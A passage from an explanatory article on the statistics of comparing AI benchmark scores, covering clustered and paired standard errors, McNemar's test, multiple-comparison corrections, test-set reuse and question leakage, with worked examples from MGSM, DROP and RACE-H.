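# When a plug-in z-test is valid for comparing AI benchmark scores

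## What a plug-in z-test assumes about benchmark questions

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a model's score is usually its average over the whole set. Two models almost never get the same score. Part of the gap may reflect ability and part is luck, since a different batch of equally good questions, or a second run on the same batch, would have produced a different gap. The z-test is the standard way to judge whether luck alone could explain the gap. The analyst divides the gap by its standard error (the standard deviation the gap would show if the evaluation were repeated many times with newly drawn questions) and compares the result with the normal distribution. The test is called "plug-in" because the true standard error is unknown, so the analyst plugs in an estimate computed from the same scores.

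The usual formula for estimating the standard error treats every scored answer as an independent observation. But benchmark questions often come in groups, such as a dozen questions about one passage or one problem translated into ten languages. The effect of grouping on the standard error depends on how strongly scores within a group are correlated and on what the analyst wants the score to describe.

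Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compares two invented models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", on several tests, including MGSM, a real benchmark of 250 grade-school maths problems, each in ten languages, for 2,500 questions in total. Galleon scores 75.3% and Dreadnought 78.0%, a difference of 2.7 points that could be noise.

### From two scores to a p-value

Write $s_i$ for a model's score on question $i$, $n$ for the number of questions and $\bar{s}$ for the average score. The usual estimate of the standard error of $\bar{s}$ is

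$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2\right)}$$

The part in brackets is the sample variance, which measures how much scores vary from one question to the next. Dividing it by $n$ gives the variance of an average of $n$ independent questions. When every answer earns either 0 or 1, the formula reduces (apart from a negligible factor) to

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

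Both are naive standard errors, in the sense that they take the $n$ scores to be independent. For Galleon the second formula gives 0.86 percentage points, and for Dreadnought 0.83. The simplest standard error for the gap is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, here 1.196 points. (This ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, so that some shared difficulty cancels out of the gap.)

The z statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, $z = 2.7/1.196 = 2.26$. The p-value is $p = 2(1-\Phi(|z|))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, under the null hypothesis that the two models are equally good. Here $p$ is 0.024, below the customary threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval, the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.4 to 5.0 points. Over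 many repetitions of the evaluation, 95% of intervals built this way should contain the true gap. Coverage is the share that actually do.

So Dreadnought seems to be the better model. The arithmetic is fine, but the p-value is too small.

### Why an estimated variance can stand in for the true one

The variance of the scores is a nuisance parameter, a quantity the test requires but the benchmark is not meant to measure. Two theorems together justify replacing the true variance with an estimate.

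The central limit theorem covers the case where the true standard error is known. For a large number of independent scores with finite variance, the distance of $\bar{s}$ from its expected value $\mu$, divided by the true standard error, follows approximately a standard normal distribution. Slutsky's theorem then deals with the estimate. Suppose one random quantity approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, and a second quantity converges to a non-zero constant. The ratio of the two then approaches that normal distribution divided by the constant. To apply it, split the plug-in statistic into two factors:

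$$\frac{\bar{s}-\mu}{\widehat{SE}} = \frac{\bar{s}-\mu}{SE_{\text{true}}} \times \frac{SE_{\text{true}}}{\widehat{SE}}$$

The first factor approaches a standard normal distribution. If the estimate $\widehat{SE}$ is consistent, meaning that its ratio to the true standard error converges to 1, the second factor drops out and the plug-in statistic is approximately standard normal as well. With 2,500 independent questions and a score near 75%, the estimated standard error typically misses the true one by about 1% of its size, which is too little to matter. (In small samples both approximations can fail.)

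Textbooks often add that the ordinary sample standard deviation is suitable only for "an independent sample". This means that the observations must be independent of one another: once you know a model's overall success rate, its result on question 12 should carry no further information about its result on question 13. The same questions can be used to estimate both the gap and its variance, though some readers take the phrase to require a second dataset for the variance. Slutsky's theorem sets no condition on how the numerator and denominator relate, because the denominator converges to a constant and so its dependence on the numerator doesn't affect the limiting distribution. The test therefore works even with 0/1 scores, where the variance estimate $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$ is a function of the mean $\bar{s}$.

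Estimating the variance from a second dataset would not fix the real problem, which is that the questions are grouped. Using the sample variance of 2,500 new questions grouped in the same way, dividing it by 2,500, and taking the square root would give the same wrong standard error.

### Where dependence enters

The variance of an average has an exact expansion that holds with or without independence:

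$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(s_i) + \sum_{i \neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,s_j)\right]$$

If the scores are independent, every covariance is zero. If they also share a common variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the mean is $\sigma^2/n$, which the naive formula estimates. If the questions instead fall into clusters, groups whose scores may be correlated because they share a source, only covariances within a cluster can be nonzero. MGSM contributes 2,500 variances to the first sum and 22,500 within-cluster covariances to the second (each of its 250 problems supplies $10 \times 9$ ordered pairs). Because there are nine such covariances for every variance, even weak correlation can have a large effect on the total.

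It would be natural to suspect the sample variance here, and with many small clusters that suspicion is mistaken. The squared deviations from the sample average satisfy

$$\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2 = \sum_i (s_i-\mu)^2 - n(\bar{s}-\mu)^2$$

so the expected value of the sample variance is $\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})\right)$. In the worst case on MGSM, where a model gets all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong, $\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})$ is $\sigma^2/250$. The sample variance then comes out about 0.4% too low on average, which nobody would notice. In that same case the naive formula reports $\sigma^2/2500$ for the variance of the average, a tenth of the truth. The estimate of how much one question's score varies is fine. The mistake lies in dividing it by $n$.

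Hansen and Lee (2019) prove in *Asymptotic Theory for Clustered Samples* that an average of clustered observations converges to its expected value under very mild conditions, provided that the largest cluster's share of the data shrinks to zero. The sample variance is a combination of the average score and the average squared score, so it converges too when the result applies to both. The condition on cluster size matters because, if one cluster kept a fixed share of a growing benchmark and a model's scores inside it were all identical, the randomness in that cluster's shared score would never average out.

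### The design effect

How wrong is it to divide by $n$? Take clusters of equal size $m$ and let any two scores in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, the intraclass correlation. Each question has $m-1$ companions and shares a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with each of them. The second sum in the expansion is then $n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

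The quantity in brackets is the design effect, the true variance of the average divided by the variance it would have if the questions were independent. The term comes from survey research, where interviewers often visit several households in one neighbourhood. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would measure the score equally well. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a design effect of 1.5, which widens a confidence interval by about 22.5%.

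When clusters are large, even a small correlation between questions in the same cluster can substantially reduce the information an evaluation provides. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that with $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of ten and 3.4 for clusters of 25. With clusters of 25, the evaluation provides about 29% as much information as the same number of independent questions would.

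The intraclass correlation is also the share of the total variance in scores that lies between clusters. If a model solves half of the MGSM problems with probability 0.9 in any language and the other half with probability 0.6, its expected score is 75%. The total variance of a 0/1 score with that mean is 0.1875, and the variance between problems is 0.0225, so $\rho$ is 0.12. With ten languages per problem, even this small correlation gives a design effect of 2.08, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 1,200 independent ones.

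Real clusters vary in size. Anglin follows the usual survey advice and replaces $m$ with the average cluster size, which is a reasonable approximation when sizes are similar. The exact expression, still with a common $\rho$, replaces $m$ with $\sum_c n_c^2/n$, where $n_c$ is the size of cluster $c$. This weights each cluster by the number of questions in it, and the result can differ greatly from the simple average. For example, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 500 stand alone and 500 are in ten clusters of 50, and scores within each cluster are identical. The 510 clusters have an average size just under two, so the approximation gives an effective sample size of about 510, while the exact expression gives 39. Hansen and Lee construct a large-sample version of this case, in which the many small clusters determine the cluster count while the few large ones determine the precision.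 A high number of clusters is therefore weak evidence of precision if a few of them contain much of the benchmark.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looked for this kind of grouping in the text of benchmark questions. It represents each prompt as a point, with similar texts close together, and computes the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clumps. Every benchmark in the comparison, or subject category within a large benchmark, scored above 0.6. This is decent evidence that prompts resemble one another in groups, but it doesn't give a value for $\rho$. The standard error depends only on the correlation between scores, and a model's successes on two similarly worded questions can be unrelated.

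### The clustered standard error

Estimating $\rho$ is optional. The clustered standard error adds the within-cluster covariances directly from the data:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i \neq j \text{ in } c} d_i\, d_j}$$

Here $d_i = s_i - \bar{s}$ is question $i$'s score minus the overall average, and the inner sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in cluster $c$. Each product is positive when the two scores fall on the same side of the average and negative when they fall on opposite sides. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives roughly the naive standard error. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. Miller derives the formula by treating the average as a regression on only a constant, then applying the cluster-robust variance formula that economists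 have long used.

An equivalent method, which may be easier to remember, is to subtract the overall average from every score, add up the results within each cluster, square each total, sum the squares, divide by $n^2$ and take the square root.

The clustered formula allows clusters to differ in size and in how strongly their questions are correlated. The main alternative, a random-intercept model, gives each cluster its own shift up or down and estimates one variance for all the shifts. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the two approaches agree when questions within a cluster are equally correlated. When some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, the clustered formula still estimates the right variance, but the model's single variance is only a pooled approximation.

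Under somewhat stronger limits on cluster size, Hansen and Lee also prove that the clustered variance estimate is consistent and that the normal limit still holds when this estimate replaces the true variance. This justifies the plug-in step for clustered data, as the Slutsky argument does for independent questions. The result holds whether precision grows with the number of questions, with the number of clusters or at some other rate, and the analyst need not know which. It requires many independent clusters, none of them dominant, and the analyst must know which questions belong together.

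Miller's clustered standard errors for Galleon's and Dreadnought's MGSM scores are 1.6 and 1.5 points, nearly double the naive ones. Combining them as before gives the gap a standard error of about 2.2 points, a z statistic of 1.23 and a p-value of 0.22. Accounting for the shared questions reduces the standard error to 1.7 points in Miller's example and the p-value to about 0.11. The lead could easily be noise on either calculation.

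### What a wrong standard error does to the error rate

Suppose the estimated standard error converges to the wrong value, too small by a factor $r$. Slutsky's theorem still applies, because a wrong constant is a constant. Under a true null hypothesis the z statistic then approaches a normal distribution with standard deviation $r$ where it should have standard deviation 1. The test rejects whenever $|z|$ exceeds 1.96, and a normal variable with standard deviation $r$ does that with probability

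$$2\left(1-\Phi(1.96/r)\right)$$

Since $r$ is the square root of the design effect, clusters of ten with $\rho = 0.1$ give an $r$ of 1.38, which raises the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test to about 16%. Adding more questions does not lower this rate if the cluster size and $\rho$ stay the same, because $r$ does not change.

Miller measured the ratio of clustered to naive standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM and on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, RACE-H and DROP, which ask several questions about each passage. The table shows the formula's results for those ratios and for some round values.

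| Naive standard error too small by a factor of | Measured by Miller on | Nominal 5% test rejects a true null | Nominal 95% interval covers the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | RACE-H | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 1.5 | | 19% | 81% |
| 1.88 | MGSM | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | | 51% | 49% |
| 3.05 | DROP | 52% | 48% |

On DROP, a naive test of whether a model's true score equals some fixed figure would reject a correct figure more than half the time. On RACE-H, it would reject a correct figure only slightly more often than it should. These ratios are for one model's score and may not hold for the gap between two models, where shared difficulty partly cancels.

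Simulations by Anglin offer a rough check on the formula. They tested a text classifier with about 90% accuracy on about three texts per person, with an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.1. The design effect is 1.2, so intervals that ignore the grouping should contain the true value about 92.6% of the time. In Anglin's simulations, the coverage of such intervals averaged about 92%. These intervals came from a bootstrap, which resamples the data at random thousands of times and needs no formula for the standard error. Resampling texts one by one also assumes that they are independent, so the bootstrap fails in the same way unless it resamples whole clusters, keeping each person's texts together.

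The standard error can also be too large. If it is twice as large as it should be, $r$ is 0.5 and a nominal 5% test rejects a true null about once in 11,000 tries. Such a test will also miss many real differences.

### Two things a score can describe

The analysis so far treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. Miller explicitly supposes that they are drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. The standard error then describes how far the score might be from the model's average over that population. But someone may care only about the questions in the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the broader universe of similar questions.

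The difference comes down to which kinds of luck count. One kind is question sampling noise, which arises because a benchmark happens to contain these questions and not others. The other is answer noise, which arises because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on a second try. Let $x_i$ be the model's probability of answering question $i$ correctly. For independent questions with one 0/1 answer each, the variance of the score as a measure of the wider population is

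$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \mathrm{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{n}$$

The first term is question sampling noise and the second is answer noise. The first term is zero for a claim about the fixed questions, because the $x_i$ no longer vary between repetitions.

The within-cluster covariances vanish along with it. Ten translations of a hard problem have correlated scores because whoever drew that problem drew ten hard questions at once. If the problem is a permanent part of the target, its difficulty is a constant, and what remains is the randomness of ten answers that the model generated separately. The imaginary model from earlier, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 on the two halves of MGSM, shows the size of the effect. For the 2,500 questions as they stand, its score has a standard error of 0.81 points. The naive formula gives 0.87. For a wider population of problems, each in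 ten languages, the correct figure is 1.25. The naive standard error is a little too large for the first claim and much too small for the second, on the same data. (Estimating the 0.81 in practice takes more than one answer per question, because a single answer can't separate a hard question from an unlucky try.)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an extreme example. Model A gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. B is certainly better on those 100 questions. But the result is almost no evidence about other questions, because the choice of questions alone gives the number correct a standard deviation of 5. NIST found a milder form of this in its evaluation of 22 models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly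 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the data alone, here the benchmark scores, can't show which standard error to use. Their example, from economics, estimates the average effect of a treatment. They built a population of ten million people in 100 clusters, made the treatment help in half of the clusters and harm in the other half, and repeatedly drew about 1% of the people at random, so every cluster appeared in the sample. Ordinary standard errors averaged 0.007, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors averaged 0.051, and their intervals were far too wide, containing the true effect every time. If the same 100 clusters had been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would have been right and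 the ordinary ones wrong, but nothing in the sample would have shown the difference. They write that both standard errors are correct, "but for different estimands", meaning different quantities that an analyst might be trying to estimate.

Wang thinks the fixed-question view suits only special cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a list of open problems that matter in themselves. That seems right, because in most comparisons between models, people read a lead on MGSM as a lead in multilingual arithmetic. The relevant population then includes problems that aren't in the benchmark, so the standard error has to be clustered by problem.

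The wider claim rests on an idealisation, because benchmark authors seldom draw questions at random. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) acknowledges that the examples are "potentially hand curated" but still models them as independent draws from one distribution. A clustered standard error relaxes the independence assumption, but it can't correct for authors who chose unusually hard problems or kept only those that an earlier model got wrong. That kind of selection shifts the score itself, and the score's variance doesn't reveal that shift.

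## Two or more models answering the same questions

The two-sample z-test calculates the standard error of the gap between two scores as $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, which is correct if each model answered its own random set of questions. On a benchmark, both models answer the same questions, so an easy set raises both scores together and the scores are not independent. This usually makes the calculated standard error of the gap too large, whereas the grouping of questions makes a standard error too small.

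### The covariance term

Write $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$ for the paired difference, model A's score minus model B's score on question $i$. The gap between the two benchmark scores is the average of these differences. To find the variance of one difference, subtract its expected value and square the result:

$$(d-\mu_d)^2 = (s_A-\mu_A)^2 + (s_B-\mu_B)^2 - 2(s_A-\mu_A)(s_B-\mu_B)$$

Taking expected values on both sides gives

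$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

For independent questions, dividing by $n$ gives the variance of the gap. The unpaired test leaves out the covariance.

Miller attributes the covariance between two models' scores to question difficulty. The models generate their answers separately, so the random parts of their scores are unrelated, and only their success probabilities on each question can be correlated. The covariance is positive if the same questions tend to be hard for both models, which Miller expects even when the models are unrelated.

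If both models' scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, the variance of a difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, and the unpaired standard error is too large by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r}$. When $r = 0.5$, it is 41% too large, so a nominal 5% test rejects a true null only about 0.6% of the time. The inflated standard error also makes the unpaired test miss many real differences.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose a benchmark draws each question from coding or history with equal probability. Model A solves 90% of the coding questions and 50% of the history questions, and model B does the reverse. Both have an expected score of 70%, but the covariance is −0.04. The unpaired standard error is about 8% too small, and the test rejects a true null about 7% of the time. A negative covariance requires two models with opposite strengths, which is unusual among general-purpose language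 models.

The analyst doesn't need to know $r$ or its sign. The paired standard error comes from treating the differences as a single list of scores:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i-\bar{d})^2\right)}$$

Any dependence between the models is now inside each $d_i$. The central limit theorem and Slutsky's theorem require only that the differences on separate questions be independent of one another. (Questions that share a passage can break this, in which case the differences need a clustered standard error.)

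### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose A solves 700 of 1,000 independent questions and B solves 670, with this overlap:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 580 | 120 | 700 |
| A wrong | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

The gap is 3 points. If the scores are treated as unpaired, the variance of the difference per question is $0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0.33 = 0.4311$, so the standard error is 2.08 points, $z$ is 1.44 and the p-value is 0.15. An analyst using this test would conclude that the difference is not statistically significant.

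If the models' successes were unrelated, the two models would have about 469 solved questions in common. They have 580 in common, so the covariance is $0.58 - 0.469 = 0.111$, a correlation of 0.52. Subtracting twice the covariance from 0.4311 leaves 0.2091. The standard error falls to 1.45 points, $z$ rises to 2.07, and the p-value drops to 0.038. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, compared with −1.1 to 7.1 for the unpaired interval.

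The only extra requirement for pairing is access to the scores on each question. If the true gap is 3 points and the models overlap this much, a new evaluation with 1,000 questions has a 55% chance of reaching significance with the paired test and a 23% chance with the unpaired one.

### McNemar's test

When every score is 0 or 1, the paired test is almost identical to a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only A solves and $c$ the number that only B solves. Each of these $b + c$ questions has a squared difference of 1 and every other question has a difference of 0, so (apart from the negligible choice between $n$ and $n-1$)

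$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}$$

Under the null hypothesis the expected gap is zero, so McNemar's test drops the last term in the denominator. It then squares the ratio:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

In the example, this is $900/210 = 4.29$, and the p-value is again 0.038. Wang shows that resampling whole questions in a bootstrap leads to nearly the same calculation.

If the models are equally good, a question that only one of them solves is equally likely to have been solved by either, like a coin toss. Model A solved 120 of the 210 such questions. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, computes the p-value directly from the binomial distribution and needs no normal approximation. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) keeps the approximation but subtracts 1 from $|b-c|$ before squaring, a "continuity correction" that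 accounts for counts being whole numbers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the uncorrected formula to one model's results on the same prompts in Chinese and English, since the test works for any two measurements on the same items.

With 210 disagreements, the choice hardly matters, because the exact and corrected versions both give a p-value of 0.045. With only ten disagreements, split 8 to 2, the uncorrected p-value is 0.058 and the exact one is 0.109, so the exact version is the safer default when disagreements are few.

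Questions that both models solve, or both fail, affect the size of the gap but not McNemar's statistic. A 120-to-90 split on a benchmark of 10,000 questions gives the same p-value as before, but the gap is only 0.3 points, which few people would care about. The gap and its interval are therefore worth reporting along with the p-value.

### How much models usually overlap

How large is the covariance on real benchmarks? Wang computed the paired variance for all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of scored answers, and concentrated on pairs with similar scores. The total was predictable from accuracy alone. If $p$ is the accuracy of one of the two models, then

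$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) \approx p(1-p)$$

The right-hand side is also the variance of a single model's 0/1 score, so the paired standard error of a gap is about equal to the naive standard error of one score. For models of similar accuracy, the unpaired formula gives a standard error about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. In the example, $0.70 \times 0.30$ is 0.21, and the exact value is 0.2091.

For two models with equal accuracy, the rule is equivalent to assuming a correlation of one half between their scores. Wang explains this with a simple model in which both have the same success probability $u$ on each question, and $u$ varies between questions according to a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, so it is close to 0 or 1 for most questions. The variance of $u$ is $p(1-p)/2$, which is also the covariance between the two models' scores. Subtracting it twice from $2p(1-p)$ leaves $p(1-p)$.

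The rule is useful because published results often give the accuracy and the number of questions but not the scores on individual questions. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 questions. At 50% accuracy, the rule gives a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap has to reach about 8 points to be significant. Under the unpaired formula, it would have to reach roughly 11.

Wang notes exceptions to the rule. On multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, lucky guesses are unrelated between models, so the variance is closer to the unpaired value. The rule also assumes one answer per question. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, answer noise contributed about twice as much to the paired standard error as the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers can bring the standard error well below the value the rule predicts. A comparison in *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research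 agents, may show the same effect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4% on 268 shared questions. The rule predicts a p-value near 0.5, and the reported McNemar p-value is 0.243. Neither is significant, but the reported value is lower, plausibly because a majority vote over three runs decided each answer and removed some of the noise.

### Six models and fifteen comparisons

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes applied unpaired and paired tests to six small open models with similar scores (23.8% to 29.1%). The models answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly at the 5% level with the unpaired test, and five did with the paired test.

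It would be a mistake to conclude that pairing made no difference. The standard error of a gap was about 1.6 points unpaired and 1.3 points paired, so a gap had to exceed roughly 3.1 points in one test and 2.5 in the other. None of the 15 gaps happened to fall clearly between those thresholds. (The $p(1-p)$ rule predicts a standard error of 1.1 points. The models overlapped less than usual, perhaps because guessing accounts for a fair share of correct answers at such low accuracy.)

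A bigger problem is the number of tests. Each has a 5% chance of a false positive when the models are equal, and the chance of at least one grows with every pair compared. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions 2,000 times. At least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19% of the runs. Six independent tests would have given 26%. The simulated figure is lower because each model appears in three comparisons, so a lucky score affects all three and false positives tend to occur in the same runs.

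The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, and in the simulation it brought the rate down to 4%. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as often. It compares the smallest of 15 p-values with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, combines Holm's procedure with McNemar's test.

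On MMLU-Pro, three of the five significant pairs survived either correction. Pairing mattered here, because unpaired tests at the Bonferroni threshold, using the standard errors that Mandujano Reyes reports for each model, would leave only one significant pair. One of the three surviving pairs, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, is borderline. They differ by 3.8 points, and a different but equally defensible statistical model of the same data gave a p-value of 0.0034, just over the cutoff of 0.0033.

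### Every comparison uses the same draw

Pairing removes the effect of question difficulty that two models share, but some luck remains in which questions the benchmark contains. If a benchmark happens to contain a lot of geometry, a model that is good at geometry has an advantage over every rival.

Suppose models A, B and C have scores with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $r$ with one another. The covariance between A's lead over B and A's lead over C is

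$$\mathrm{Cov}(A-B,\,A-C) = \sigma^2 - r\sigma^2 - r\sigma^2 + r\sigma^2 = \sigma^2(1-r)$$

This is half the variance of either lead, so the two leads have a correlation of one half. Beating ten rivals on one benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence than beating one rival on ten independent benchmarks. Averaging A's lead over ten such rivals reduces its standard error by 26%, while ten independent replications of a single comparison would reduce it by 68%. If the rivals come from one model family and share its weaknesses, they add even less. A multiple-comparison correction limits false positives among the tests, but independent replication requires new questions.

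### Repeated use of a public test set

All of these tests assume that developers chose their models without looking at the benchmark scores. But developers often try many versions and keep the one that scores best. If 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 70%, and their scores on 1,000 questions have a correlation of 0.5, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. A paired test against a rival model doesn't separate this excess from a real difference in ability.

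The error can be larger when each new version depends on earlier results. For $k$ models fixed in advance, the largest error in their scores is, in theory, around $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) notes that a simple adaptive strategy can push the error to around $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with $k$. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrates the problem with an example in which an analyst uses the same held-out dataset to choose variables and to test the resulting classifier. Neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap fixes this, because both still use the same data for choosing and testing.

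Surprisingly, several studies in 2019 found that reusing test sets did little harm. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models kept almost the same order. Models that had gained most on the old tests gained even more on the new ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

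*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle shows competitors their scores on one part of the test set and decides the winner by their scores on another part, which stay hidden until the end. The two scores were usually close. One of the exceptions had about 4,000 test examples, but they were all brain recordings from seven people, so its effective sample size was probably tiny.

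Models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which helps explain these results. On ImageNet, Mania and colleagues found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 in Wang's rule. Models this similar share most of their sampling error, so trying many of them gives fewer chances for one to outscore the rest by luck.

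Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, make a related argument from pairing, after reconstructing 50,000 lost test images from the handwritten-digit benchmark MNIST. They imagine two classifiers with 200 and 170 errors on 10,000 images, where 40 errors belong only to the first and 10 only to the second. The second classifier's lead remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 4,545 comparisons. But after a correction for only 50 experiments, the interval around the first classifier's error rate is already 2% plus or minus 0.5, too wide to exclude the second's 1.7%. Rankings on a reused test set should therefore outlast the scores themselves. (The correction assumes that the researchers planned all the comparisons in advance.)

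*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still treats the 2019 findings as evidence that reuse did little harm to rankings, but those findings came mostly from benchmarks with one headline score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that also publish scores by task, which give a developer many more ways to come first at something. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by creating up to 32,768 random "routers", each of which sends every prompt to one of two real models, and combining the luckiest by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 0.8% to 76% of trials, depending on the benchmark. When it revealed task scores for every router that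 no earlier submission had beaten on every task, the range was 88% to 100%. This was a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

Language models can also learn the test questions during training, which the image classifiers of 2019 mostly could not. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares results on 89 coding tasks and slightly modified versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The ranking stayed the same, as it had on ImageNet. Some of the drop may be because the modified tasks are harder.

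The same paper has stronger evidence from four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. After answering one test question, some of them wrote out others from the same test set word for word, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way. Its average over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four, at 85.2%. When every leaked question was counted as wrong, its average was the lowest, at 68.6%. Its lead therefore depended on questions it had memorised, but it isn't necessarily the weakest of the four, because it might have solved some of those questions anyway.

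Standard errors don't account for the bias from leaked questions, and a more precise test is more likely to give a significant result because of it. Suppose A and B are equally good, with the same overlap as in the 1,000-question example, and leaked questions add 2 points to A's score. The unpaired test finds a significant difference in about 8% of evaluations, and the paired test in about 28%. Adding more questions with the same rate of leakage would raise both figures. The remedy is to test on questions that neither the developers nor the models have seen.

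## Questions that share a passage or are translations of one another

On DROP, RACE-H and MGSM, the questions come in groups, so one model's lead over another on one question may be related to its lead on others in the same group. How much this affects a comparison is uncertain, because Miller's measurements on these benchmarks are for single scores, and there is much less evidence on gaps between two models.

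### How the three benchmarks came to have clusters

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses about 7,000 passages from Wikipedia, many of them American football game summaries or history articles. Paid workers saw five random passages at a time and were asked to write at least 12 questions in total, on any of the five. They could submit only questions that an existing reading model, BiDAF, got wrong. The test portion has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, an average of 16.4 per passage.

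RACE-H consists of multiple-choice questions from English exams that teachers in China wrote for high-school students (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017, *RACE*). Its test set has 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages, or about 3.3 per passage.

MGSM uses the first 250 problems from the test set of GSM8K, an English benchmark. Professional translators put them into ten languages, including French, Thai and Swahili (*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, 2022). Each problem has the same numerical answer in every language. The usual count of 2,500 problems excludes the English originals.

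The ten versions are not always equivalent. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found translation errors in some of them, including one that turned "Tuesday" into "Thursday". Most models still gave the intended answer to that question. An error that misled models would make one version harder than the other nine and weaken the correlation within the cluster.

### Measured errors of single scores

The table gives the standard errors, in points on a 100-point scale, behind the ratios that Miller reported in 2024 for Anthropic models. The design effect is the square of the ratio, and the last two columns are calculated from it.

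| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size | Intraclass correlation if clusters were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
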